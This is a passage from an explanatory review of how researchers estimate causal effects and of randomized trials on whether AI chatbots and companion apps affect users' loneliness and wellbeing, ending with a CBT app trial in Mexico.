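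The trial's result fits the last explanation, but it also fits following advice having no effect. If following advice caused the whole gap in each group, it would have raised average wellbeing by 0.756 × 0.11 = 0.083 among people who discussed a problem and by 0.595 × 0.17 = 0.101 among people who discussed a hobby. The predicted difference is −0.018, almost exactly what the trial found. If following advice did nothing, and the two conversations were otherwise equally useful, the predicted difference would be zero, which is also well inside the interval. The result does not fit a full 0.11 gain from following personal advice combined with no gain from hobby advice, which would have put the personal-advice groups about 0.08 ahead.

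The effect of access to personal details is easier to isolate because the researchers randomized it. Compared with advice given without those details, access raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08). But people who got the personalized advice ended up no better off than the hobby group.

Every participant talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. Both kinds of conversation might have helped equally, harmed equally or done nothing. Wellbeing was roughly back at its starting level by the follow-up, but a comparison group that had no conversation would be needed to show where it would otherwise have been. The second half of the paper's title, "but it does not improve their well-being", is stronger than the design can support. Researchers also paid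 the participants to have a single conversation with a model from 2024, which may be quite unlike seeking help during a crisis.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later trial, included the missing group by randomly assigning 1,400 US adults to one of three AI advisers or to no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, while the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The trial can therefore compare people with and without an assigned chatbot, but any difference could come partly from sitting down 12 times to think about a personal problem.

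### How adjustment works

Researchers who can't randomize try to build a fair comparison group from people who didn't use the system. The imaginary chatbot's users average 7.2 on a wellbeing scale and non-users average 6.7, but the chatbot adds only 0.1. Suppose the other 0.4 comes from optimism. Without the chatbot, optimists would average 7.5 and everyone else 6.5, and optimists make up 60% of users but only 20% of non-users. If a survey recorded optimism, an analyst could give the optimistic non-users more weight, so that they counted for 60% of their group too. The reweighted non-users would average 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 7.1, and subtracting this from 7.2 gives the chatbot's true effect of 0.1.

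Matching does much the same by pairing each user with a similar non-user. Regression fits an equation that predicts wellbeing from chatbot use and characteristics such as optimism, age and income, and analysts treat the coefficient on chatbot use as the chatbot's effect. When there are too many characteristics to match on directly, analysts often use the propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics is a user.

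Machine learning can select from thousands of characteristics and pick up complicated patterns among them. Statisticians now favor methods that predict both who uses the system and how each person would fare without it, then use the first prediction to correct errors in the second. These methods are called doubly robust because, in large samples, the answer is right if either prediction model is right. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* adapts the idea to missing ratings, using simulated ratings from an AI persona as an input to the prediction.

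All of these methods rely on the same assumption. In the notation used earlier, with X for everything the analyst has measured, it is:

E[Y₀ | D = 1, X] = E[Y₀ | D = 0, X]

Statistical adjustment assumes that users and non-users with the same measured characteristics would have fared equally well, on average, without the system. If optimism affects both who uses the system and how well they fare, and the survey contains neither a measure of optimism nor a proxy for it, a better algorithm won't remove the resulting bias.

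In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, a review of four decades of this research, Imbens and Xu (2024) stress a further condition called overlap, which requires that users have counterparts among the non-users. If nearly every student at a university uses a chatbot, the few who don't are probably unusual, and a regression will extrapolate from them to estimate how the users would have done without it. Analysts should also avoid adjusting for anything the system may have changed. If a chatbot makes people less lonely, adjusting for their current loneliness removes part of the benefit the analyst is trying to measure.

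Panel data follow the same people over time, so researchers can compare how much each person's wellbeing changed. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between people, measured or not, such as lifelong optimism, as long as that effect stays constant. But the comparison works only if the wellbeing of users and non-users would have changed by the same amount without the system. That is unlikely to hold for people who start using a chatbot because they are having a terrible month.

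### Sensitivity to what nobody measured

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong the unmeasured differences would have to be to overturn a result. The economist Emily Oster proposed a popular version. It uses two clues: how far the estimate moved when the analyst added controls, and how much more of the variation in the outcome those controls explained. Statisticians write the share of variation explained as R². In its simplest form, the calculation is:

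corrected effect = adjusted effect − δ × (raw gap − adjusted effect) × (R²max − R²adjusted) ÷ (R²adjusted − R²raw)

Here δ measures how strongly the unmeasured differences are related to using the system, relative to the measured ones. R²max is the share of variation that measured and unmeasured factors could explain together. The analyst can't estimate either number from the data, so has to assume both. A common benchmark sets δ at 1 and R²max at 1.3 times the adjusted R².

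Suppose the chatbot survey recorded age, income and health but not optimism. Adjusting for these three reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises R² from 0.05 to 0.25. The benchmark then gives an R²max of 0.325 and a corrected effect of 0.225, more than double the true 0.1. An analyst who assumed an R²max of 0.45 would get 0.1, and one who assumed 0.55 would get zero. The calculation is useful because it makes the assumption explicit, but a result that passes this check isn't necessarily true.

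The Illinois figures show how this can go wrong. Controls reduced the apparent saving from $137 to $104 a month, and the common benchmark would reduce it only to about $94 if participation alone explained almost none of the variation in spending. The lottery, however, showed no saving.

### Job training as a test of the methods

Researchers can check these methods by applying them where a randomized trial has already measured the effect. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work program, which gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. The women were on welfare, and the men were former drug addicts, former offenders or high school dropouts. In the trial, training raised annual earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women, in 1982 dollars.

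LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), as an evaluator without a trial would have had to do. The table shows some of his estimates, which Imbens and Xu reproduce.

| Estimated effect on annual earnings | Men, PSID | Men, CPS | Women, PSID | Women, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
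| Randomized trial | $886 | $886 | $851 | $851 |
| Raw difference | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | −$3,357 | −$3,363 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | −$2,143 | −$2,650 |
| Difference in earnings growth | $425 | $1,714 | $3,097 | $3,578 |
| Adjusted for nearly all measured variables, including past earnings | −$1,228 | −$805 | $1,664 | $536 |

The raw comparisons made a useful program look very harmful. The bias ran the opposite way in Illinois, where the people who joined already had lower medical bills. Men who entered the training program had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Adjustment removed most of this gap, but the estimated effect for men still had the wrong sign.

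Comparing growth in earnings overstated the benefit of training for women about fourfold. The women in the trial's control group got no training, yet their earnings rose by $2,942 between 1975 and 1979. Earnings in the PSID comparison group rose by only $713. People tend to enter job training when their earnings are temporarily low, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Their earnings then tend to recover even without training, which is a case of regression to the mean.

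LaLonde also tried a method developed by the economist James Heckman, which models people's decision to take part together with their earnings. It requires either a variable that affects participation but has no direct effect on earnings, or strong assumptions about the statistical distribution of everything unmeasured. One version, with the PSID as the comparison, gave estimates of −$1,333 for men and $1,129 for women. LaLonde called the results a "considerable range of imprecise estimates." *Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction for a different kind of selection, people dropping out between its two surveys. LaLonde's results are a reason not to treat the dropout problem as solved, though they don't show that the correction fails there.

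Some of LaLonde's estimates were close to the right answer, but an evaluator without the trial wouldn't have known which ones to believe.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results using propensity scores on a subset of the men for whom they had two years of past earnings. Their estimates came close to the trial's estimate for that subset, $1,794. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, several of them based on machine learning. With the CPS as the comparison, every estimate was positive and several were close to the trial's. After they dropped people who had no good counterpart, the estimates were all close to one another and to the trial's.

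The same methods did worse with the PSID. Their estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Dropping people without counterparts made the estimates more consistent, but they were all negative, while the trial's estimate for the remaining men was $306. The margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain this disagreement. Even so, agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right, because they can all omit the same variable.

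Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, estimating an effect they knew to be zero. They used 1975 earnings as the outcome, which the later training couldn't have changed. Every method found a large negative "effect" with either survey as the comparison. The CPS success was therefore probably partly luck, and Imbens and Xu warn that it may have given researchers false confidence.

Adjustment passes this test in some settings. Imbens and Xu also reanalyzed a study of Massachusetts lottery players that included six years of earnings from before they won. Winners of large and small prizes differed in some ways, but the placebo tests strongly supported the adjusted comparison. Researchers could run a similar check if they had measured each person's wellbeing several times before that person started using a chatbot, but not if they surveyed people only once, after they had started.

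### Five thousand variables about each Facebook user

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had more than 5,000 variables about users, compared with LaLonde's handful. These included people's interests, their earlier dealings with the advertiser, and Facebook's predictions of how they would respond to an ad. The study covered 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, extending an earlier comparison of only 15. Each experiment randomly selected which users could see a campaign.

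To imitate an advertiser who hadn't run an experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group. Among people who were eligible to see the ads, they compared those who saw one with those who didn't. The results below are median lifts, where lift is the percentage by which an ad increases some action among the people who see it, compared with what they would have done otherwise.

| Action | Randomized experiments | Machine-learning adjustment | Propensity-score matching |
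|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The machine-learning method's adjusted estimate came closer to the experiment's result than the raw comparison did in about four out of five cases, and it often removed at least half of the error. But in about three-quarters of cases, the adjusted estimate still differed from the experiment's result by more than chance could explain. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because Facebook picks ads through rapid auctions and doesn't normally keep all the details that determined who saw which ad.

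The comparison with AI is inexact because Facebook's software largely decides who sees an ad, while people mostly decide whether to use a chatbot. An AI company might correct for selection better if it understood why people signed up. But it may know a great deal about its users and almost nothing about people who have never opened an account, whereas Facebook had thousands of facts about the people who never saw the ad.

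Gordon and colleagues also found that the relative errors were largest where the advertising's true effect was smallest. Small benefits are hard to measure this way because even modest selection bias can be larger than the effect itself.

### Bias that averages zero

The advertising estimates were mostly too high, and LaLonde's raw comparisons were far too low. *How Biased are Observational Methods in Practice?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of programs, using randomized trials in which some people didn't take up the program they were offered. As in Illinois, researchers can use such trials to compare participants with non-participants and also to get a randomized estimate. The bias in the observational estimates averaged zero but varied widely from case to case.

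An average bias of zero is reassuring only to someone who can average over many programs. A person deciding whether one particular chatbot helps its users doesn't know the size or direction of the bias for that chatbot. In *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2024), the same team used 44 trials of development programs to widen the margins of error of observational studies so that they allow for unknown bias. With those margins, even an observational study with infinitely many participants couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

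That threshold comes from development programs, and the right one for AI might be higher or lower, but 0.3 SD is far larger than any of the wellbeing differences in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. If AI advice had benefits as small as those differences, an ordinary comparison of users with non-users would be unlikely to reveal them, however many users the company had. Bernard and colleagues suggest that each new trial that permits both kinds of estimate adds to what researchers know about the bias, which should eventually let them use narrower margins.

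### The case for careful observational work

Medical researchers have had more success, partly because they plan observational studies as though they were trials. In a target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would like to run, including who could enter, which treatments they would compare, and when follow-up would start. They then apply those rules to existing health records. This prevents some errors, such as comparing long-standing users, who have already shown that they tolerate a drug, with people who have never tried it.

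*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* reviews how often target trial emulations agree with real trials. In 79% of comparisons, chance could explain the difference between the two results. By a second measure, based on the estimates themselves, 69% agreed. These rates are respectable, but a study with wide margins of error can count as agreeing with a trial even when its estimate is far off. The review also cites less encouraging work by Hemkens and colleagues, who looked only at observational studies published before the corresponding trials, when the trial results were still unknown. Those studies tended to overestimate the benefits of treatment markedly.

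Drug research also shows that agreement on average can hide individual errors. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 earlier reviews and finds no significant difference, on average, between observational and randomized results. Yet in 43.2% of comparisons, the difference met the paper's definition of extreme.

Some of these disagreements come from differences in study design rather than selection bias. The RCT-DUPLICATE consortium used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials, chosen because the claims recorded the necessary details. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, an exploratory analysis of that project, links the variation in results to differences in design between the trials and their emulations. If an observational study covers older patients or a different way of taking the drug, it answers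 a different question from the trial, and both may be right. Similarly, a survey of people who have relied on a chatbot for a year may disagree with a trial of one 20-minute conversation even if neither is biased.

Studies of chatbots lack some of the advantages that make drug studies work. Insurance records cover people who don't take a drug as well as those who do, and they include diagnoses and dates. Researchers can also compare two drugs for the same illness, so that everyone in the study has sought treatment. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare people who start using one chatbot with people who start using another, following both groups from the first day. That could show which chatbot is better, but not whether either is better than an alternative such as a walk with a friend.

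A chatbot's reply depends partly on random draws, so two people who ask the same thing in the same situation can get different answers by chance. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* develops methods for using data from such systems to estimate the effects of particular features of a response without a new experiment. A developer could use them to learn whether factual answers keep people engaged, or only seem to because students with homework ask for more facts. But everyone in the logs already uses the chatbot, so the data can't show how they would have fared without it.

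## Do conversations with AI make people less lonely?

Loneliness is the feeling of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. People can feel lonely even around others, so researchers usually ask separately about how lonely people feel and how much time they spend with others. People tend to say they feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. Trials that followed people for several weeks have mostly found no lasting benefit, and loneliness rose in the largest one.

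### Relief after a conversation

AI companions are apps that give the user an artificial friend, partner or confidant to talk to. The best evidence in their favor comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026). Its first study examined user reviews, which suggest that the apps help with loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Like other ratings, the reviews may also miss people who tried an app and gave up on it.

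The second study is stronger because it compared talking to an AI companion to other ways of passing the time, such as watching YouTube videos. Only talking to another person relieved loneliness as much. Without these comparisons, the relief could have come from taking a break, or from answering the same question twice. A demand effect is harder to rule out, because participants can guess the hoped-for answer more easily after talking to a warm and attentive chatbot than after watching a YouTube video.

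In another study, De Freitas and colleagues followed people through a week of daily chatbot sessions. Loneliness fell after each session, and on four of the seven days the chatbot users were less lonely than a control group. The drop from before to after a session shrank as the week went on. This could be because people arrived each day a little less lonely and had less loneliness to relieve, or because the novelty was wearing off and the sessions were helping less. The comparison with the control group is the better guide, and its results were mixed.

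A week is also too short to show what happens in the second month. *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a Knowledge at Wharton article from the school where co-author Stefano Puntoni teaches, describes the relief as lasting "at least for a short time."

### Surveys of people who use chatbots for company

Survey results are much less encouraging. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes an online survey of nearly 3,300 people in Germany. Those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life or current events often felt lonelier and more isolated than those who didn't, and this was particularly true of men and young people.

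*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, though about half used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Those who chose companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, by 0.48 on a standardized scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The wellbeing questions covered loneliness, mood, life satisfaction, social support and belonging. The gap was wider among people who used chatbots intensively or shared a lot about themselves.

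In the same survey, people who used chatbots more intensively overall had higher wellbeing. Neither this correlation nor the one between companionship use and lower wellbeing shows what effect the chatbots had, though a company could conclude from the first that its product was good for people and a critic could conclude the opposite from the second.

The companionship gap could arise simply because lonely people turn to chatbots for company, even if the chatbots help them. The imaginary chatbot raised its lonely users' wellbeing by half a point, but they were still half a point below non-users. Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence of this selection. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they also disclosed more to them. Single people, however, were slightly less likely to use them for companionship.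 In a French survey by the research center Crédoc, people who used AI for emotional support, friendship or romance had more active social lives than average but still felt lonely. An analyst who adjusted only for the number of friends would miss people who have plenty of friends but confide in none of them.

One of Zhang and colleagues' results is weak evidence against a benefit from chatbots. If chatbots could substitute for missing friends, the link between having few friends and low wellbeing should be weaker among people who use them for companionship than among other users. The survey found no evidence that it was. But people with few friends who seek out a chatbot may be lonelier than others with equally few friends, which could hide a benefit.

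*Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year and reached 37% of them. At the second survey, those who used chatbots intensively, for companionship, or to share personal matters had lower wellbeing, even after adjustment for their wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with people in person, which accounted for most of the association. The paper suggests that chatbots displace human contact and that this lowers wellbeing.

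The timing of the measurements makes that hard to establish. The link depends on chatbot use at the second survey, when participants also reported their wellbeing and their time with other people. Someone whose relationship had ended a month before that survey would probably see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot did her no harm. Chatbot use at the first survey can't have resulted from a later breakup, and it had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later.

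More frequent surveys can help show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. The results suggest that lonely people who turn to chatbots may become lonelier. This is better evidence than a single survey, but each survey asked about chatbot use over the previous four months, and the troubles that make people lonely can also take months to unfold. A person whose marriage is slowly failing may start confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel loneliest in autumn.

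### A trial in which everyone used ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss anything they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). This made nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT.

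Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized less with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that either change could have come from something else, such as holidays or the season, because the study had no group that went without a chatbot.

The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and became more emotionally dependent on it. But this comparison is observational, because the participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for troubles that began during the month.

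Fang and colleagues adjusted their randomized comparisons for time spent, which can bias the results because the assigned version of ChatGPT affected how much time people spent. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Someone who typed to ChatGPT for six minutes a day was therefore keener to use it than most of the text group, while six minutes was ordinary for the expressive voice group. If keener people also tend to be lonelier, text users will look lonelier than voice users who spent the same amount of time, even if the two versions have identical effects.

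In the adjusted results, text users were slightly lonelier. People assigned personal topics were also slightly lonelier than people who could discuss anything, whose conversations ran almost a minute longer on average. The adjustment could have produced both differences, which were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04. A revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

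### Chatbots against word games and journals

Two smaller trials included people who didn't talk to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

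Neither loneliness nor a broader measure of social health differed significantly between the two groups at any point. Halfway through, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players, but the difference was gone by the last day. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

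Participants' own opinions of Replika were more favorable than these results. People who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. By the last day the correlation was 0.71. Yet they did not score significantly better on the 18-item social health questionnaire. Guingrich and Graziano treat the reported impact as a sign that talking to chatbots can affect how people deal with one another. It may be, but people who have warmed to Replika might also credit it with an improvement that didn't happen, which would explain their questionnaire scores.

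Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) included a human alternative to a chatbot in their experiment. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some students chatted with "Sam," a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

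Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of chatting didn't make them less lonely. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* adds that the texters felt less isolated than the journal writers, while Sam's users ended up just as lonely as the journal writers. This comparison between groups matters more than the texters' drop in loneliness, since many new students would probably have settled in over those two weeks anyway.

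Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Lead author Ruo-Ning Li suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot doesn't need. A more mundane possible explanation is that the human partner was another first-year student, whom participants might run into at lunch. The students who had texted each other were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

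According to UBC, the researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful. The trial also cannot rule out a small benefit, because each group had only about 100 students.

### The French trial

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran a far larger trial for *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They randomly assigned half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. These participants could choose the chatbot and how long to talk. Suggested subjects included their day, feelings, goals and worries, according to the trial's published *Questionnaire*. The control group used AI as usual and noted any days when they discussed something personal with it.

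People assigned to talk with a chatbot became lonelier than the control group. They were less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group spent less time in person with friends and family.

Before the trial began, Fréget and colleagues set out opposing predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words or encourage them to brood. They might also help people cope and so strengthen their other relationships, or become a comfortable substitute for those relationships. The researchers also specified in advance which outcomes they would examine and how they would correct for testing several at once, which makes it unlikely that they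 selected the unfavorable results afterward.

Osmonbekov reports that people assigned to have the conversations enjoyed them and, on average, rated them as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. This comparison is less reliable than the one for loneliness because the *Questionnaire* let people who hadn't had personal conversations with an AI mark the question "not applicable," so the control group's ratings came only from people who had chosen to have them. Still, a company that asked its users how pleasant they found their chats would get favorable answers even though the chats were, on average, making those users lonelier.

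The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much lonelier people became. The trial's plan was for 8,000 people to complete both surveys, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of life satisfaction scores was about two points on the 0-to-10 scale, that would be roughly an eighth of a point. A trial of this size can detect effects too small for most people to notice, and the effects could all be small even if they are consistent across several outcomes.

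The answers were also self-reported, and the order of the questions may have influenced them. In the first survey, the questions about life satisfaction and loneliness came before any about AI, but in the second, the AI questions came first. Someone who has just reported confiding in a chatbot on 25 days may then describe herself as lonelier than she otherwise would. Both groups got the same questions, but the chatbot group had more conversations to report. Counts of dinners eaten alone are probably less sensitive to question order, and they also got worse.

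Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people slightly less inclined to call somebody or go out. The researchers anticipated this and asked people who had discussed a conflict with an AI how much it took their side. But the trial randomized the conversations as a whole, so it can show that they increased loneliness more easily than why they did.

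### Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks

A Stanford-led trial instead took AI away from people who already used it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and half for a single day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

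Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD in the two-week group relative to the one-day group (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.19, calculated from the reported p-value). The two-week group also interacted with more people in person and reported more social support. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD (interval about 0.03 to 0.30). The intervals overlap so much that the effect may not have grown. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing at either point.

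These participants mostly didn't use ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers' explanation is that people ask ChatGPT for things, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise ask someone they know, such as their mother. Some of the written answers support this. In 7.7% of them, participants described turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, and in 18.8% they described seeking more contact in general. But 42.3% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

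A further analysis linked the fall in loneliness to more time spent socializing and greater satisfaction with it. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They randomly assigned people to take a break from AI, but not to socialize more, so people who were becoming less lonely for other reasons might also have socialized more.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who managed the full two weeks received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the single day. People who gave up a useful tool for two weeks might want to believe it was worthwhile. The groups also had different dropout rates, with 85.9% of the two-week group completing the last survey of the main study, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. If sociable people in the one-day group dropped out, the remaining members would look lonelier and exaggerate the benefit of the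 break. If lonely people dropped out, the true benefit would be larger than the estimate. Reweighting the data to account for the dropouts gave similar results, but this corrects only for measured differences.

The later result may not be an after-effect of the break, because the two-week group reported still using AI less. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' usage didn't differ significantly. The two-week group may have turned to other assistants less often, or underestimated their use. If they underestimated it because they felt they ought to have changed, they might have underestimated their loneliness too.

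### Why the results differ

| Study | Activity assigned | Comparison | Length | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Daily session with a companion | Control group | 7 days | Lower on four of seven days |
| Fang and colleagues | Different kinds of ChatGPT conversation | One another | 28 days | Tiny differences at most |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
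| UBC | Supportive chatbot | One-sentence journal | 14 days | No better than the journal |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversation with AI | Life as usual | 28 days | Increase |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 14 days | Decrease of 0.10 SD |

The findings differ partly because researchers asked about loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured it immediately before and after a conversation, while the second French survey asked people how lonely they had felt over the past two weeks. Both results can be accurate. Suppose a nightly chat lowers someone's loneliness by one point for an hour, or seven point-hours a week. Suppose also that, because the chat makes her feel less lonely, she skips one evening a week with friends that would have lowered her loneliness by two points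 for five hours. She gains seven point-hours of relief and loses ten, so her week is lonelier overall even though every before-and-after measurement shows an improvement.

No trial has yet followed that whole sequence in the same people. The results from the Canadian students show that a better mood after each conversation does not necessarily lead to less loneliness. In the French trial, people had pleasant conversations but also ate more dinners alone.

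The results also depend on what the comparison group does. Replika and the word games took up about the same amount of time, so if either kept people from seeing their friends, the other probably did too, and the effect would cancel out. The French control group had no daily task apart from noting down any personal conversations, so any harm from fitting an extra conversation into the day would count against the chatbot. But a brief chat leaves most of an evening free, so lost time alone seems unlikely to explain the French result. The chat would have to change what people feel like doing afterwards. As for the experiments with YouTube videos, a chatbot can easily relieve more loneliness than a video but less than a friend.

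Users of companion apps also sought them out, while many people in the French trial talked to an AI about their feelings only because a survey asked them to. A daily assignment to discuss your worries could make you dwell on ones you would otherwise have forgotten, but someone who opens an app at night because nobody else is awake is already dwelling on them. The French trial measures the average effect of the assignment on its participants, and the effect on those who would have chosen the conversations anyway might be better or worse.

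Opportunities for human contact vary as well. First-year students live among hundreds of potential friends, and Stanford's participants had colleagues and relatives to turn to when ChatGPT was unavailable. Elizabeth Dunn, the Canadian trial's senior author, suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. This result is encouraging, but the decline in loneliness could be regression to the mean.

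### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of AI companions can fairly claim that a conversation often makes people feel less lonely for a while, and that it does so more than a simple distraction would. De Freitas goes further, writing in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima that the best companion apps "really do work—and work well" for people who want to beat loneliness. The experiments show that people feel better after a conversation, but the longer trials give little reason to believe that the apps make people lastingly less lonely. De Freitas also acknowledges in the article that nobody yet knows whether the apps will be a good substitute for human connection or will isolate people from it.

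Critics can fairly claim that a month of daily personal conversations with AI made French adults lonelier on average, and that regular ChatGPT users felt slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI. They have much weaker evidence that Character.AI harms the people who use it for companionship. The surveys of those users point in the same direction as the French trial, but selection could explain them. Even if companionship use lowered wellbeing by 0.10 SD, as much as two weeks without AI reduced loneliness in the Stanford trial, that would explain only about a fifth of the 0.48 gap between companionship users and everyone else.

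## Where have randomized trials found that AI helps its users?

The clearest benefits have come from apps that teach people ways to manage distress. In the largest trial of such an app, it improved Mexican women's mental health for at least six months, although only about a third of them were still using it after two months. Anyone who judged the app by its retention would probably have concluded that it didn't help.

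### A therapy app in Mexico

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, a commercial app based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of the things that lift their mood. Mindsurf users can keep a mood diary, assess their own symptoms, follow guided exercises and talk to an AI agent, which also directs them to exercises that suit their problem.

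The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram for women in Mexico interested in a study of emotional wellbeing. The ads didn't mention an app, so they had no special appeal to people who like apps. To qualify, women had to be aged 18 to 50, have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and have a household income below about $1,435 a month. The researchers randomly gave 983 women free access to Mindsurf and put 981 on a six-month waitlist as a control group. Between 82% and 95% of the women answered each of the three follow-up surveys, and response rates didn't detectably differ between the groups.

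The main outcome was an index combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. Women offered Mindsurf scored better than the waiting group by 0.31 SD after one month, 0.32 SD after two and 0.25 SD after six. Across the three surveys, 50% of the women offered the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the waiting group. Severe depression was also less common among women offered the app, which is some reassurance about safety. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include women who were offered the app but didn't download it. Since 87% did download it, the effect on those women is only slightly larger, at 0.33 SD.

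Women offered the app also reported sleeping about ten minutes longer a night and missing 0.08 fewer days of work a week. That is a 16% reduction, or about two days over six months (95% interval half a day to three and a half days). They felt 0.20 SD less isolated, whereas most of the loneliness trials found no lasting improvement. They were also more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month (about 20%, compared with 15%), so the app doesn't seem to have displaced human care. The researchers estimated that the extra therapy explained at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

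Before seeing the results, 25 experts forecast that mental health would improve by 0.13 SD after three weeks, less than half the gain the trial found after a month.

### Benefits that outlasted use

In the first week, 82% of the women offered Mindsurf opened it. That share fell to 56% by week four, 36% by week eight, and about 10% by week 26. Women with access for the full six months used it for a total of four hours on average. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that usage figures can understate the value of technology that teaches skills or habits, because people may stop using it once they have learned what they need. They point out that investors and donors often treat declining use as a sign that a product doesn't work.

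A second experiment tested part of this argument. After three months, the researchers randomly extended full access for half of the women who had the app, while the other half kept only the mood diary. By the end of the trial, the women with extended access had used the app 39% more (242 minutes, compared with 174), but their mental health was no better. The estimated difference was −0.03 SD (95% interval about −0.16 to 0.10), where negative values mean worse mental health.

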